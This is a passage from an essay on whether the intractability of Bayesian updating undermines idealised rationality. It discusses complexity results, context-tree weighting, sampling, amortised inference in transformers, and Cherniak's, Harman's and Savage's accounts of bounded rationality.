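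Cooper's network illustrates the reason. Suppose we take as evidence that all the conditions hold, and estimate the probability that the first switch is on, with an error below one half. If the switch is on in every solution, the true probability is 1, so the estimate is above one half. If it is off in every solution, the estimate is below one half. If it is on in some solutions and off in others, either position will do. We set the switch to the position the estimate favours, add that to the evidence, and repeat for the next switch. After $n$ rounds every switch has a position, and these positions form a solution if the list has one, so even a very crude estimator would solve 3-SAT.

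The networks in this argument contain probabilities of exactly zero and one. But in 1997 Dagum and Luby showed that a randomised method gives good estimates in polynomial time if no probability in the tables is close to zero or one and the agent has only a few observations to take into account.

*Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure* (2011), by Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij, responds to cognitive scientists who model the mind as Bayesian. When critics object that the calculations would take too long, these scientists reply that the brain only approximates them. Kwisthout and coauthors don't deny that the brain might run approximation algorithms, but they argue that calling the algorithms approximate doesn't explain how they could be fast, since the approximations are intractable too. A proper explanation has to name a restriction on the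 problems the brain faces and show that problems with this restriction are tractable.

*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu 2026) applies the same test to decisions. The decision maker has no table of the signal's probabilities but knows how the signal is generated, in the form of a circuit that computes it from the true state of the world and some random bits. Suppose a regulator must approve or reject a drug that is either safe or unsafe. The right decision is worth 10, rejecting a safe drug 5, and approving an unsafe one 2. A regulator who rejects every drug without reading any test results always gets at least half of the best possible payoff.

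Liu proves that, unless P equals NP, no deterministic polynomial-time method can guarantee more than that half, even 51 per cent, after every signal and for every circuit. Choosing the exactly optimal action every time is hard on an even weaker assumption, and is easy only when one action is best whatever the truth is.

A weaker requirement is to do well on average rather than for each signal. If safe and unsafe drugs are equally common, a regulator who rejects every drug scores 7.5 on average, while one who always knew the truth would score 10. Guaranteeing more than 75 per cent of the best achievable average for every circuit is again intractable, though the proof uses a stronger assumption, on which several cryptographic systems also rely.

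Liu finds that limiting the number of different signals that can occur does restore tractability. If the test has only 20 possible results, the regulator can simulate the circuit, count how often each result occurs with safe drugs and with unsafe ones, and act on those counts. By Liu's formula, about 14,000 simulated tests for each kind of drug are enough to achieve 95 per cent of the best possible average, with 99 per cent confidence that the sample wasn't misleading. The number of simulations grows in proportion to the number of possible signals, so the method is impractical for a 100-bit report, which could take any of $2^{100}$ forms. Limiting the signals also helps only with the average. If the guarantee has to hold after each signal, the problem is hard even with two possible signals.

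The regulator has only two hypotheses, safe and unsafe. The problem is hard because it is difficult to compute how probable the evidence is under each one, not because there are many hypotheses. One could fairly count each setting of the circuit's random bits as a separate hypothesis, which would give exponentially many, but the hard part would still be working out what a single theory predicts rather than choosing among theories.

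### The shape of the network

Graph structure is the best understood of the restrictions that make exact updating fast. In the winter example, frost has no further bearing on the school once we know whether there was ice and whether a pipe burst. We can therefore split the calculation into two groups, one with frost, ice and pipe and the other with ice, pipe and school, and pass subtotals for ice and pipe between them.

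In a larger network, we look for many such overlapping groups, connected like the branches of a tree, and keep the largest group as small as possible. The *treewidth* $w$ is one less than the size of that largest group, so it is 2 in the example. Exact updating over $n$ yes-or-no variables then takes roughly $n\times2^{w+1}$ steps. A chain of 100 variables, each depending only on the one before, has treewidth 1 and needs about 400 steps. If the same 100 variables form a ten-by-ten grid, each depending on its neighbours above and to the left, the treewidth is 10 and updating needs about 200,000 steps. Both networks have $2^{100}$ possible states. The method is useless for a thousand-by-thousand grid, which has treewidth 1,000.

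*The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2010), by Kwisthout, Hans Bodlaender and Linda van der Gaag, argues that no other feature of the graph can make inference fast when the treewidth is large. Cooper's theorem rules out a fast method that works for all networks. The 2010 result rules one out for every family of network shapes in which the treewidth keeps growing, if the method has to handle any probabilities in the tables. It assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which is widely believed but unproven.

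### After the exponential time hypothesis

The hypothesis allows for methods faster than trying every setting of the switches. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes one from 1985 that solves 3-SAT with $n$ switches in time proportional to about $1.618^n$. For 100 switches, that means about $8\times10^{20}$ steps instead of $10^{30}$. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that such improvements have a limit: for some constant $\varepsilon>0$, no method solves every case in $2^{\varepsilon n}$ steps.

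The algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic announced on 26 October 2026 run faster than any such lower bound allows. OpenAI's paper has the same title as Cook's post, and Anthropic's is *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The proof assistant Lean, which checks a proof line by line, has verified both results. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the time bound verified for OpenAI's algorithm is slightly weaker than the one in the paper, but still strong enough to refute the hypothesis. Impagliazzo and Paturi are organising an outside review with Ryan Williams, who had doubted the hypothesis for years. In an interview that The Standard carried, Paturi said he expected the research built on the hypothesis to survive in some form, and Impagliazzo said he foresaw no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside the field.

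Both algorithms can count solutions as well as find them, and exact Bayesian updating is a kind of weighted counting. So exact updating should also have a subexponential algorithm, at least for networks with small tables and probabilities of a few digits. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times*, a 2026 paper, gives examples of hard problems that don't benefit, in which the solution has to form one connected piece. Expressing that requirement takes about $n\log n$ switches, and the extra factor of $\log n$ cancels the gain.

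The new algorithms, as they stand, will never be useful in practice. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimated how large a problem must be before Anthropic's method beats the best older ones. Even with Majdoddin's improvements, the estimate for 3-SAT in general is about $2^{8{,}600{,}000{,}000}$ switches, while the observable universe contains about $2^{266}$ atoms. OpenAI's method beats the older ones only on even larger problems. Majdoddin also proves that no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can beat the older methods below about $2^{6000}$ switches, so better engineering of the same idea won't make it practical.

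The theory needs only a modest repair. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) return to a conjecture that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt made in 1990. It implies that no method solves 3-SAT in $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps, for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$. An algorithm with an exponent of $n^{0.99}$ would refute it, but the new algorithms shrink the exponent by a factor smaller than any fixed power of $n$. Brunner and colleagues prove that many of the old lower bounds follow from this conjecture with a slightly smaller exponent. Their rule applies directly to Cooper's translation, because it produces a network whose size is proportional to the list of switches and conditions. If the conjecture is true, no method can update every network of $N$ variables exactly in $2^{N^{0.99}}$ steps.

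The results of Cooper, Dagum and Luby, and Liu never depended on the exponential time hypothesis, so they stand. The 2010 theorem on treewidth did depend on it and loses its proof. The theorem may still be true, and nobody has found a fast method for the networks it covered. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, shows how such a result might be proved from another standard assumption. This assumption is that no method can find $k$ people who all know one another among $n$ people in time $F(k)\times n^c$, where the power $c$ stays the same however large $k$ gets. Molter uses it to recover bounds in terms of treewidth for colouring graphs and several similar problems, with a technical condition on what counts as an improvement.

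Something similar should work for Bayesian networks. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag started from a theorem about constraint problems that used the exponential time hypothesis, and translated it into networks. An older, less precise theorem about constraint problems, by Martin Grohe, Thomas Schwentick and Luc Segoufin, needs only the assumption that Molter uses. The translation doesn't involve the refuted hypothesis, so applying it to the older theorem probably still shows that unbounded treewidth rules out polynomial time. The more precise estimate of how fast the running time must grow does not follow in the same way.

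### Hard problems that people solve

In 2006 David Applegate and colleagues solved a larger problem than the Swedish tour of 24,978 places. They established the shortest tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip, using the equivalent of about 136 years of processing on a single machine. The number of possible tours of those points has about 386,500 digits. Nobody knows the shortest tour of 1,904,711 cities and towns around the world, but a lower bound like the one for Sweden shows that the best tour Helsgaun has found is at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest.

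One could not have told from the theory that this was possible. Brunner and colleagues show that, if Stearns and Hunt's conjecture is true, no method can solve every such problem for $n$ points in a plane in $2^{n^{0.49}}$ steps. If a typical case needed about $2^{\sqrt n}$ steps, solving the chip problem would have taken around $2^{293}$, more than all the computers on Earth could carry out in the lifetime of the universe. The solution is consistent with the bound, because the bound concerns the worst arrangement of points, and nobody lays out chips or road maps to make the problem hard.

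Some problems are hard in nearly every case. Good ciphers are designed to be, so an agent trying to infer a 128-bit key from an encrypted message faces the same difficulty as one trying to open the silent safe. Liu raises the possibility that somebody who has to disclose information might deliberately do it in a form that takes a great deal of computation to interpret. An agent's hard cases are therefore more likely to come from opponents than from nature. The tour and cipher examples don't show how often an ordinary Bayesian update is hard, which depends on the structure of the agent's model and the evidence it gets.

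### How much of premise 3 is left

All the hardness results for inference so far are conditional. If P equaled NP, the theorems of Cooper and of Dagum and Luby would rule out nothing. An unconditional result now exists for a closely related kind of sum. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude proved Valiant's 1979 conjecture.

The conjecture is about square tables of numbers. The *permanent* of such a table is a sum of products, as in a Bayesian update. Each product multiplies one number from every row, with no two from the same column, and the sum covers every way of picking them. The *determinant* has the same terms, but half of them carry a minus sign. In the example from NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, a table with 13 rows gives more than six billion terms. Schoolbook elimination still finds its determinant in fewer than 1,500 arithmetic operations.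 Claude's theorem is that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, meaning that no procedure using only additions and multiplications can compute it in a number of steps that stays within a fixed power of the table's size.

This is close to what the objector wants, a huge sum for which there is provably no quick method of a natural kind. Even so, nobody has to go through the terms one at a time. A formula that Herbert Ryser published in 1963 computes the permanent of a 13-row table in a little over 200,000 operations, about one for every 30,000 terms. The number of operations still doubles with each added row, so computing the permanent of a large table remains impractical.

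Premise 3 therefore claims too much. No hardness theorem implies that an agent must examine its hypotheses separately, and the determinant and the chain of 100 variables are counterexamples to that claim. If P and NP differ, the theorems do support a weaker premise, that no fast method gives even roughly the right posterior for every network. So a fast agent will get some probabilities badly wrong, or will sometimes have to act before it has worked them out. To get from this weaker premise to step 4, the objector needs a further reason why it would be irrational to do either.

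## Weighing many hypotheses without listing them

The chain of 100 variables has $2^{100}$ states, and an agent can sum over all of them in about 400 steps. But those states all belong to one known model, and the objector is more worried about choosing between rival models. Premise 3 fails for rival models too. An agent can sometimes sum over many rival hypotheses at once. It can also sample them, or train a network in advance to approximate the result of the full sum.

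### Context trees

Suppose somebody keeps a record of wet and dry days and wants to know the chance that tomorrow will be wet. The chance may be the same every day, or it may depend on the weather of the last day or two. One can draw each such theory as a tree that branches on yesterday's weather, then on the weather of the day before, and so on. If the past matters for at most two days, there are five trees:

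| The chance of rain depends on | Code | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 1/2 |
| yesterday | 100 | 1/8 |
| yesterday, and the day before if yesterday was wet | 110 | 1/8 |
| yesterday, and the day before if yesterday was dry | 101 | 1/8 |
| yesterday and the day before in every case | 111 | 1/8 |

The code describes a tree from the top down, with a 1 wherever the tree branches and a 0 wherever it stops early. Each bit halves a hypothesis's weight, as in Solomonoff's prior, and four of the five hypotheses have three-bit codes and so equal weight. Premise 1 requires the agent to weigh all four.

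Five trees are no trouble, but the number grows quickly. A tree of depth $D$ or less either doesn't branch at all or combines one smaller tree for days after a wet day with another for days after a dry day. The number of trees is therefore

$$N(D)=N(D-1)^2+1,\qquad N(0)=1,$$

which gives 1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and, at depth 5, 458,330. At depth 6 there are more than 210 billion.

*Context-tree weighting*, which Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995, computes the exact mixture of all these trees without going through them one by one. It uses one full tree of depth $D$. Each node stands for a context, such as "yesterday was wet", and the root stands for all days.

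1. Each node holds two counts, the number $a$ of dry days and the number $b$ of wet days that followed its context.
2. The node's estimate of the chance of another wet day is $\frac{b+1/2}{a+b+1}$. This is the Krichevsky–Trofimov or KT estimator. Multiplying together the probabilities it gave to what actually happened, day by day, gives the node's probability for its own record, $P_{kt}$.
3. Working up from the bottom, the method gives each node a weighted probability $P_w$. At the bottom, $P_w=P_{kt}$. Everywhere else,
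$$P_w=\tfrac12P_{kt}+\tfrac12\,P_w^{\text{wet}}\,P_w^{\text{dry}},$$
where the last two factors belong to the two nodes below. One half covers the trees that stop at this node, and the other half covers those that branch.
4. The value at the root is the probability of the whole record under the mixture. To predict tomorrow, the method works out what this value would be after one more wet day and divides by the present value.

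At depth 1 there are only two trees, one that branches and one that doesn't. Suppose a dry day precedes six days that alternate wet, dry, wet, dry, wet, dry. The root covers all six days, three wet and three dry, and the KT estimator assigns them a probability of 0.0049. The node for days after a dry day covers three days, all wet, and assigns them $\frac12\times\frac34\times\frac56=0.3125$. The node for days after a wet day assigns its three dry days the same probability. The branching tree multiplies the two to get 0.0977, which is 20 times the probability from the tree that doesn't branch. The mixture predicts rain tomorrow with probability 6/7, between the branching tree's 7/8 and the other tree's 1/2.

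The saving comes from the multiplication in step 3. At depth 5, each of the two nodes below the root holds a weighted total for 677 smaller trees. Multiplying the two totals gives the sum over all 458,329 pairs at once, just as $(a+b)(c+d)$ expands to the sum of all four products. Including the unbranched tree brings the number of trees to 458,330. A new day also belongs to one context of each length, so it changes only six nodes, the root and one at each of the five levels below it.

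The KT estimator is also a mixture. The chance of rain in a given context could be any number between zero and one, and the formula averages over all of them with one division. *Context Tree Switching* (2011) calls the whole method a "double mixture" because it averages over both the shapes of the trees and the chances at their ends. *Bayesian Context Trees* (2020) extends the method to more than two symbols.

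All this works only because a tree's prediction for days after rain doesn't restrict its prediction for days after sunshine. The clicking safe is easy for the same reason, since each digit is a separate problem. Context-tree weighting leaves out some short hypotheses, such as "It rains on days with a prime number", because no tree of limited depth can express them.

Solomonoff's sum has more structure than a list of $2^{100}$ programs suggests. In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) construct one program for each statistical model that has adjustable parameters and meets some technical conditions. The program uses random bits to choose the parameters and generate data. Together, its runs on different random bits give the Bayesian average over all parameter values, to within a factor of about 5.2, however long the data. Many of the programs on the list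 are therefore one program with different random bits attached, and an agent could treat them as a group, though the whole sum would still be uncomputable.

### An agent built on context trees

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) replaces the mixture in Hutter's formula with context trees and calls the resulting agent MC-AIXI. The trees predict each bit of the next observation and reward from the agent's recent history. In five of the nine test problems, the trees covered at least the last 96 bits of that history. The number of possible trees of depth 96 has about $1.4\times10^{28}$ digits, but each new bit changes only 97 nodes.

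To choose an action, MC-AIXI simulates possible futures, drawing each observation and reward from the mixture. It spends more simulations on the actions that have gone well so far, and when time runs out it takes the action with the best average result. It came close to the best possible score on eight small problems whose rules it didn't know at the start, including simplified poker and tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moved at random. For tic-tac-toe, it needed half a million moves of practice and then about four seconds of search per move on a workstation of the time.

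The choice of which futures to simulate could greatly affect the agent's score. In one problem, the agent sits in front of two doors, with a tiger behind one and gold behind the other. Listening for the tiger helps only while the agent is sitting, and it must stand up before it can open a door. MC-AIXI earned an average of 3.97 points a move. When Veness and colleagues ran the same number of simulations without a search tree to direct them, the agent lost an average of 0.97 points a move.

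The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ underlying states, in which the agent saw only its immediate surroundings and whatever lay in a straight line from it. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, when doing so is worthwhile.

These are toy problems by the standards of 2026. Veness and colleagues acknowledged that the agent does badly wherever no tree of moderate size predicts well, and they thought it unrealistic to expect it to handle real images or sound. It also needed some random exploration, because using full Bayesian planning to decide when to explore took too much computation. But it weighed an enormous number of rival hypotheses exactly and still acted within seconds, which premise 3 rules out.

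### A sample in place of the list

MC-AIXI sums over all its trees but samples only some of the possible futures. An agent can also sample hypotheses. It draws some at random, in proportion to their posterior probabilities, works out how good an action would be under each, and averages the results.

If utilities lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far off this average $\hat U$ is likely to be after $n$ independent draws:

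$$P\big(|\hat U-EU|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an error below 0.05 with 99 per cent confidence, $n$ must be at least $\ln(200)/(2\times0.05^2)$, or about 1,060. As with the simulated winter mornings, this number doesn't depend on how many possibilities there are.

Comparing many actions adds little, because the agent can use the same draws for all of them. About 2,440 draws are enough to estimate the utilities of a thousand actions, all to within 0.05, with the same confidence. The action with the best estimate is then at most 0.1 worse than the best action. (Whether so many draws are worth the time they take is another matter.)

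Drawing from the posterior can itself be hard, however. If the evidence in Cooper's network is that all the conditions hold, a single draw from the posterior is a solution to the 3-SAT problem, so anyone who could always make such draws quickly could solve 3-SAT quickly.

The usual workaround is Markov chain Monte Carlo. The agent starts from some hypothesis, proposes a small change, and accepts or rejects it based on the ratio of the new hypothesis's probability to the old one's, so it never needs the sum over all hypotheses. After enough steps, the agent visits hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probabilities. But this can take exponentially many steps if the probable hypotheses are far apart with improbable ones in between. On the silent safe, nearly every small change leads from one wrong combination to another, so the method does no better than guessing.

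A sample also usually misses rare hypotheses, which matters when the stakes are extreme. A hypothesis with a posterior of one in 100,000 has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing among 1,060 draws. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, leaving it out changes the estimate by at most 0.00001. But suppose ordinary outcomes differ by at most 1, and under this hypothesis the action would reduce utility by a million. Leaving it out then overstates the action's expected utility by about 10, more than any difference between ordinary outcomes could offset.

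Hoeffding's inequality still applies, but the number of draws it requires grows with the square of the range of utilities, and here it is about $10^{15}$. An agent that already knows which hypotheses are dangerous can manage with far fewer by drawing those hypotheses more often than their probabilities warrant and giving each such draw less weight. The objection that one neglected hypothesis could reverse the verdict therefore still holds, but only for decisions with very lopsided stakes.

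### Doing the work once

Sampling starts afresh with every decision. *Amortised inference* does most of the computation in a single training run, after which each answer takes little. The trainer picks a hypothesis at random from the prior, generates a sequence from it, and has a neural network predict each symbol in turn. The network's penalty is the *log loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. The trainer adjusts the network to reduce the loss and repeats this with a new hypothesis, millions of times.

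The network's input doesn't include the hypothesis that produced the sequence, so the Bayesian mixture's predictions have the lowest average loss. For example, if the trainer generates coin tosses using the KT estimator's prior over biases, a perfectly trained network will compute $\frac{b+1/2}{a+b+1}$, although nobody has programmed the formula into it.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tested this on sequences generated by random context trees up to 24 levels deep. The number of such trees has nearly three million digits. Over 6,000 test sequences of 256 symbols, the largest transformers (the design behind current language models) and the largest LSTMs (an older design) matched context-tree weighting, which gives the best possible predictions for these sequences. The LSTMs also handled sequences four times as long as those in training.

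Saving the results of earlier work is useful for more than prediction. *From Grind to Grasp* describes a transformer that was trained on the values a chess engine's search assigned to moves, and that plays strongly without searching. The engine still had to search, but it did so before the game.

A trained network does a fixed amount of work per symbol, no matter how many hypotheses the trainer drew on. So a network of manageable size will still get some posteriors badly wrong, if the usual assumptions about NP-hard problems hold.

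The mistakes can also be concentrated in rare worlds, as in Suwandi's planning agents. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, show how this happens even when the network only predicts. Suppose an opening sequence of symbols has a probability of one in a billion under the ideal mixture. After that opening, the network could give every symbol an even chance for a million steps, and its total loss, averaged over sequences, would rise by at most 0.001 bits, which someone who watched only the average would hardly notice.

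This problem is similar to that of a sample missing rare hypotheses, and it has a similar remedy. A trainer can include more examples of the rare cases that matter, but again somebody has to know which cases those are. Li and Teng prove that if no hypothesis is more than $C$ times as common in use as it was in training, the average error is at most of the order of $\log C+C\eta$, where $\eta$ is the excess loss in bits.

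### Whether transformers approximate Solomonoff induction

Language models learn to predict human text, not the output of random programs, so it is unclear what mixture they approximate, if any. Some researchers think it is Solomonoff's. In *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024), Young and Witbrock hypothesize that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction when they make predictions, and do so more closely than other networks. They also hypothesize that the standard training method, which makes repeated small adjustments to reduce the loss, approximates Solomonoff induction.

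Some evidence for this view comes from Grau-Moya and colleagues, who also trained networks on the output of random programs for a small universal computer. They had to limit the programs' length and running time. With unlimited data and ever looser limits, a network would converge on Solomonoff's predictions if it could represent the mixture and its training found the right settings. They call those assumptions about the network unrealistic. In practice, larger networks did better, and large transformers applied some of what they had learned to other kinds of sequence.

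In a 2025 paper, Wan and Mei use data compression to argue that training a language model amounts to a search for shorter programs. If a model gives a string a probability of $2^{-30}$, a standard technique can encode the string in about 30 bits, and the model can decode it. The code, the model and the decoder together make a program that prints the string, which is one of the programs in Solomonoff's sum. Training that lowers the loss shortens the code, which gives the program more weight in the sum.

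Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reject the conclusion. They point out that log loss rewards a network for matching its training data and contains no term for program length. Any preference for short programs has to come from elsewhere, such as the network's design or the choice of data. In the experiments with random programs, it came from the programs. They reply to Wan and Mei that one family of programs gives only a lower bound on Solomonoff's sum. That bound can rise while the other programs still hold most of the weight, and a later version of Wan and Mei's argument explicitly assumes that they don't.

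Zenil and colleagues also tested 26 language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. The models continued sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2, and the researchers compared them with a mixture of 177,591 simple programs that they could compute exactly. The test used a property of every Bayesian mixture. If a mixture gives the KT estimator a weight of one tenth, it gives any sequence at least a tenth of the probability that the KT estimator does. Each bit stands for a factor of two, so the mixture can never fall more than $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32, bits behind the estimator.

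All 26 models fell further behind than that on their worst 24-digit sequences. The best was 4.5 bits behind, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. A gap of 36.5 bits means that the KT estimator gave the sequence about 100 billion times the probability that the language model did. The researchers extended the test to 256 digits for six models. The gap levelled off at roughly 7 to 13 bits for three of them, as it would for a mixture that gave the KT estimator a smaller weight, and kept growing for the other three.

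This is good evidence that those models are not close to that particular mixture, but weaker evidence about Solomonoff's. The limit of 3.32 bits follows from the weight of one tenth, which the researchers chose. Some results also changed when they put a space after each digit, so they were partly measuring the effect of the format. Bare strings of three digits are surely rare in the text that language models learn from, and under Li and Teng's theorem, a predictor can be almost ideal on average and still fail badly on such material. Zenil and colleagues deny that their result shows what neural networks can never do. They consider newer systems such as Fable and Astra, which they say also build explicit models, better, though still limited, candidates.

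Another experiment in the same paper partly supports the objector. Zenil and colleagues showed several predictors the first 16 bits of sequences from 48 simple rules and tested them on the next 64. Context-tree weighting and a small transformer trained only on those 16 bits each got 54 per cent right, barely better than guessing. A predictor that listed 11,250 candidate rules and averaged those that fitted got 75 per cent. Listing works better when the list is short, there is little data, and the shortcut cannot express the regularity.

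Premise 3 doesn't depend on how this dispute ends. A language model might be a poor approximation to Solomonoff's mixture and still draw on far more hypotheses than it could examine one by one, as the networks trained on context trees did. The objector's better reply is that every shortcut has a drawback. Context trees exclude most programs, a sample misses most hypotheses, and a network may predict badly in rare cases. An agent that uses these shortcuts leaves hypotheses out or gives them the wrong weight, which a rational agent may not do under premise 1.

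## Whether rationality forbids leaving hypotheses out

Whether shortcuts such as context trees and sampling make an agent irrational depends on what "rational" means. The objector needs a single meaning under which premises 1 and 5 are both true.

### Why anyone would accept the rule

On the face of it, considering the combination 4417 but not 9052 without a reason to treat them differently is a mistake, because a rational choice differs from a whim mainly in being made for reasons.

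Leaving a hypothesis out also looks like giving it a prior of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by another number, so a prior of zero stays zero whatever the evidence. By contrast, a hypothesis that starts at one in a million reaches even odds after about twenty observations that are each twice as probable under it as under its rivals. The statistician Dennis Lindley called the advice to avoid priors of zero Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

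The best argument for premise 1 is about *coherence*. An agent is coherent if its probabilities obey the laws of probability, and only a coherent agent is safe from certain bets that guarantee a loss. Suppose somebody will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains tomorrow, and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells them both tickets takes £1.20 and pays out £1 whether or not it rains.

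An agent's opinions can be coherent within each decision it makes but incoherent when combined. It might treat a flood as impossible when planning a picnic and as a 1 per cent risk when buying insurance. A bookmaker who dealt with the agent on both occasions could then make a guaranteed profit. So theorists usually define coherence over everything the agent could believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, the received view is that the objects of belief are propositions, which are sets of possible worlds. A coherent agent spreads its probability over all of those worlds at once.

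Two of these arguments have quick answers. An agent that draws its hypotheses at random gives hypotheses 4417 and 9052 the same chance of being considered, which is about as fair as it can be when it has no time for both. An agent can also leave out a hypothesis without giving it a probability of zero. A detective who hasn't thought of the gardener hasn't ruled out the gardener, and may add him or her to the list of suspects tomorrow. The argument from coherence is harder to answer, because every reply has to explain how an agent can be rational without being coherent.

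### How much coherence costs

The simplest part of coherence is not contradicting oneself. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, Cherniak (1988) considered how much computation even this would take if a computer checked a set of beliefs for contradictions with a truth table. The table lists every way in which $n$ independent propositions could be true or false, so it has $2^n$ lines. Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton and has been running since the big bang, which he put at 20 billion years ago. It would have checked fewer than $2\times10^{41}$ lines, too few to finish the table for 138 propositions, which has about $3.5\times10^{41}$.

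That number reflects how slow truth tables are more than how hard it is to be consistent. If each belief connects only three of the propositions, the task is 3-SAT. The 1985 method takes about $1.618^n$ steps for $n$ propositions, so 138 propositions would take roughly $7\times10^{28}$ steps, which Cherniak's imaginary computer would finish in under three days.

Cherniak's conclusion doesn't depend on the figure, however. He estimates that a human mind holds about 2.3 million concepts, facts, memories and goals, which is far too many for the faster method as well. People also reason with "all" and "some", and Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no program can decide in every case whether a conclusion follows from its premises in a logic that includes these words. The perfect logician of decision theory would have to decide every such case, and Cherniak was surprised that nobody seemed to have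 pointed this out.

In *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, Cherniak (1983) proposes replacing perfect consistency with *minimal rationality*. A minimally rational agent makes some but not all of the useful inferences from its beliefs, and removes some but not all of the contradictions among them. An agent that made no useful inferences and removed no contradictions would hardly qualify as having beliefs.

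Cherniak's best example is penicillin. At least a decade before Alexander Fleming discovered it, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in cultures of bacteria. They also knew that a clear spot means no bacteria are growing there. Yet they didn't consider that moulds might release something that stops bacteria. According to Cherniak, they had filed the first fact under laboratory nuisances and the second under theory, and a person can only combine beliefs that are in mind together. These scientists left out an important hypothesis that was short, fitted the evidence and was true, but it would be odd to call them irrational.

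The same account covers a man who holds a lit match over a petrol tank to see whether it is empty. He knows that flames ignite petrol, but he is thinking of the match as a lamp. He seems much more foolish than the microbiologists, yet "some, but not all" doesn't distinguish his omission from theirs. Hoek (2024), in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, tries to make the requirement more definite by treating beliefs as answers to questions. A minimally rational believer connects answers that share a subject and avoids blatant contradictions, but needn't draw every consequence.

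### Harman's argument against updating on everything

The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in 1986 that people shouldn't revise their beliefs by updating probabilities, because somebody with $n$ beliefs would need probabilities for about $2^n$ combinations of them to be ready for any new evidence. In *Change in view* (2008), a reprinted chapter, Harman instead treats explicit belief as all or nothing, since a person either has a representation in memory or doesn't. Degrees apply mainly to implicit beliefs, which are more or less easy to infer from the explicit ones. Harman also recommends avoiding clutter, since a mind full of trivial consequences has less room for important ones.

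A well-known problem with all-or-nothing belief is that an author can believe every claim in a book and still admit in the preface that it probably contains a mistake, which makes the author's beliefs inconsistent. Using probabilities removes the inconsistency. If the author is 99 per cent sure of each of 1,000 independent claims, the chance that they are all true is about one in 23,000.

Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, replies that $2^n$ assumes the worst case, in which every belief bears directly on every other. For example, Millgram's beliefs about the corner grocery store affect his beliefs about East Asian politics only through the belief that the newspaper on sale there is genuine. A Bayesian network can omit connections between beliefs that don't directly affect each other, and if the remaining connections form a tree, updating is fast. Harman's count therefore has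 the same weakness as the count in premise 2.

One compromise is that people keep probabilities in the background but treat some claims as certain while they make a particular decision. This would answer the worry about zero probabilities, because the certainty lasts only as long as the decision. In *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?*, Julia Staffel identifies a problem with this compromise. On the usual account, people switch into and out of these temporary certainties by something very like Bayesian updating, which is the calculation the certainties were meant to spare them. Simpler ways of switching are available, but they can leave a person's opinions incoherent. An agent that leaves hypotheses out to save effort may therefore be unable to guarantee coherence without making that effort after all.

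### Savage's small worlds

Leonard Savage, who put the modern theory of rational choice on its mathematical footing, recognized this problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He wrote that the proverb "Look before you leap", taken to its limit, would require a person to picture every way the world could be and then choose one plan for an entire lifetime. Savage thought this ridiculous, and said that nobody can plan a picnic or play a game of chess on that principle, even after cutting down the possibilities as far as is reasonable.

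Savage's alternative was to work with *small worlds*. A small world sorts the possible states of the real world into a few groups and ignores the differences within each group. For the picnic, "wet" and "dry" might be enough. Every possible state falls into one of the groups, so none gets a probability of zero. The method can also treat tied hypotheses equally. A burglar deciding whether to try 4417 on the safe needs only two groups, "it opens at 4417" and "it opens at some other number", with probabilities of 1 and 9,999 in 10,000. The combination 9052 has an equal share of the second group's probability, even if the burglar has never thought of it.

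Grouping does least harm when the differences within a group don't matter to the decision. But "wet" covers both drizzle and a flash flood, and somebody who has forgotten about floods will misjudge how bad a wet picnic would be. Savage stated a mathematical condition under which the probabilities in a small world agree with those in the full one, but he had no practical test for whether it holds. He also admitted that he could give no rule for choosing a small world. He suspected that the choice was a matter of judgement and experience, and that there were no sharp general principles for making it.

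This admission somewhat supports the objection. Savage shows that an agent can apply decision theory without examining every possibility separately, but the theory doesn't specify which distinctions the agent can safely ignore.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

Coherence also requires an agent to give every mathematical truth a probability of one, whether or not anybody has proved it, because a mathematical truth holds in every possible world. Philosophers call this *logical omniscience*. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience*, describes an absurd consequence of the corresponding assumption about knowledge: anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic also knows all the theorems.

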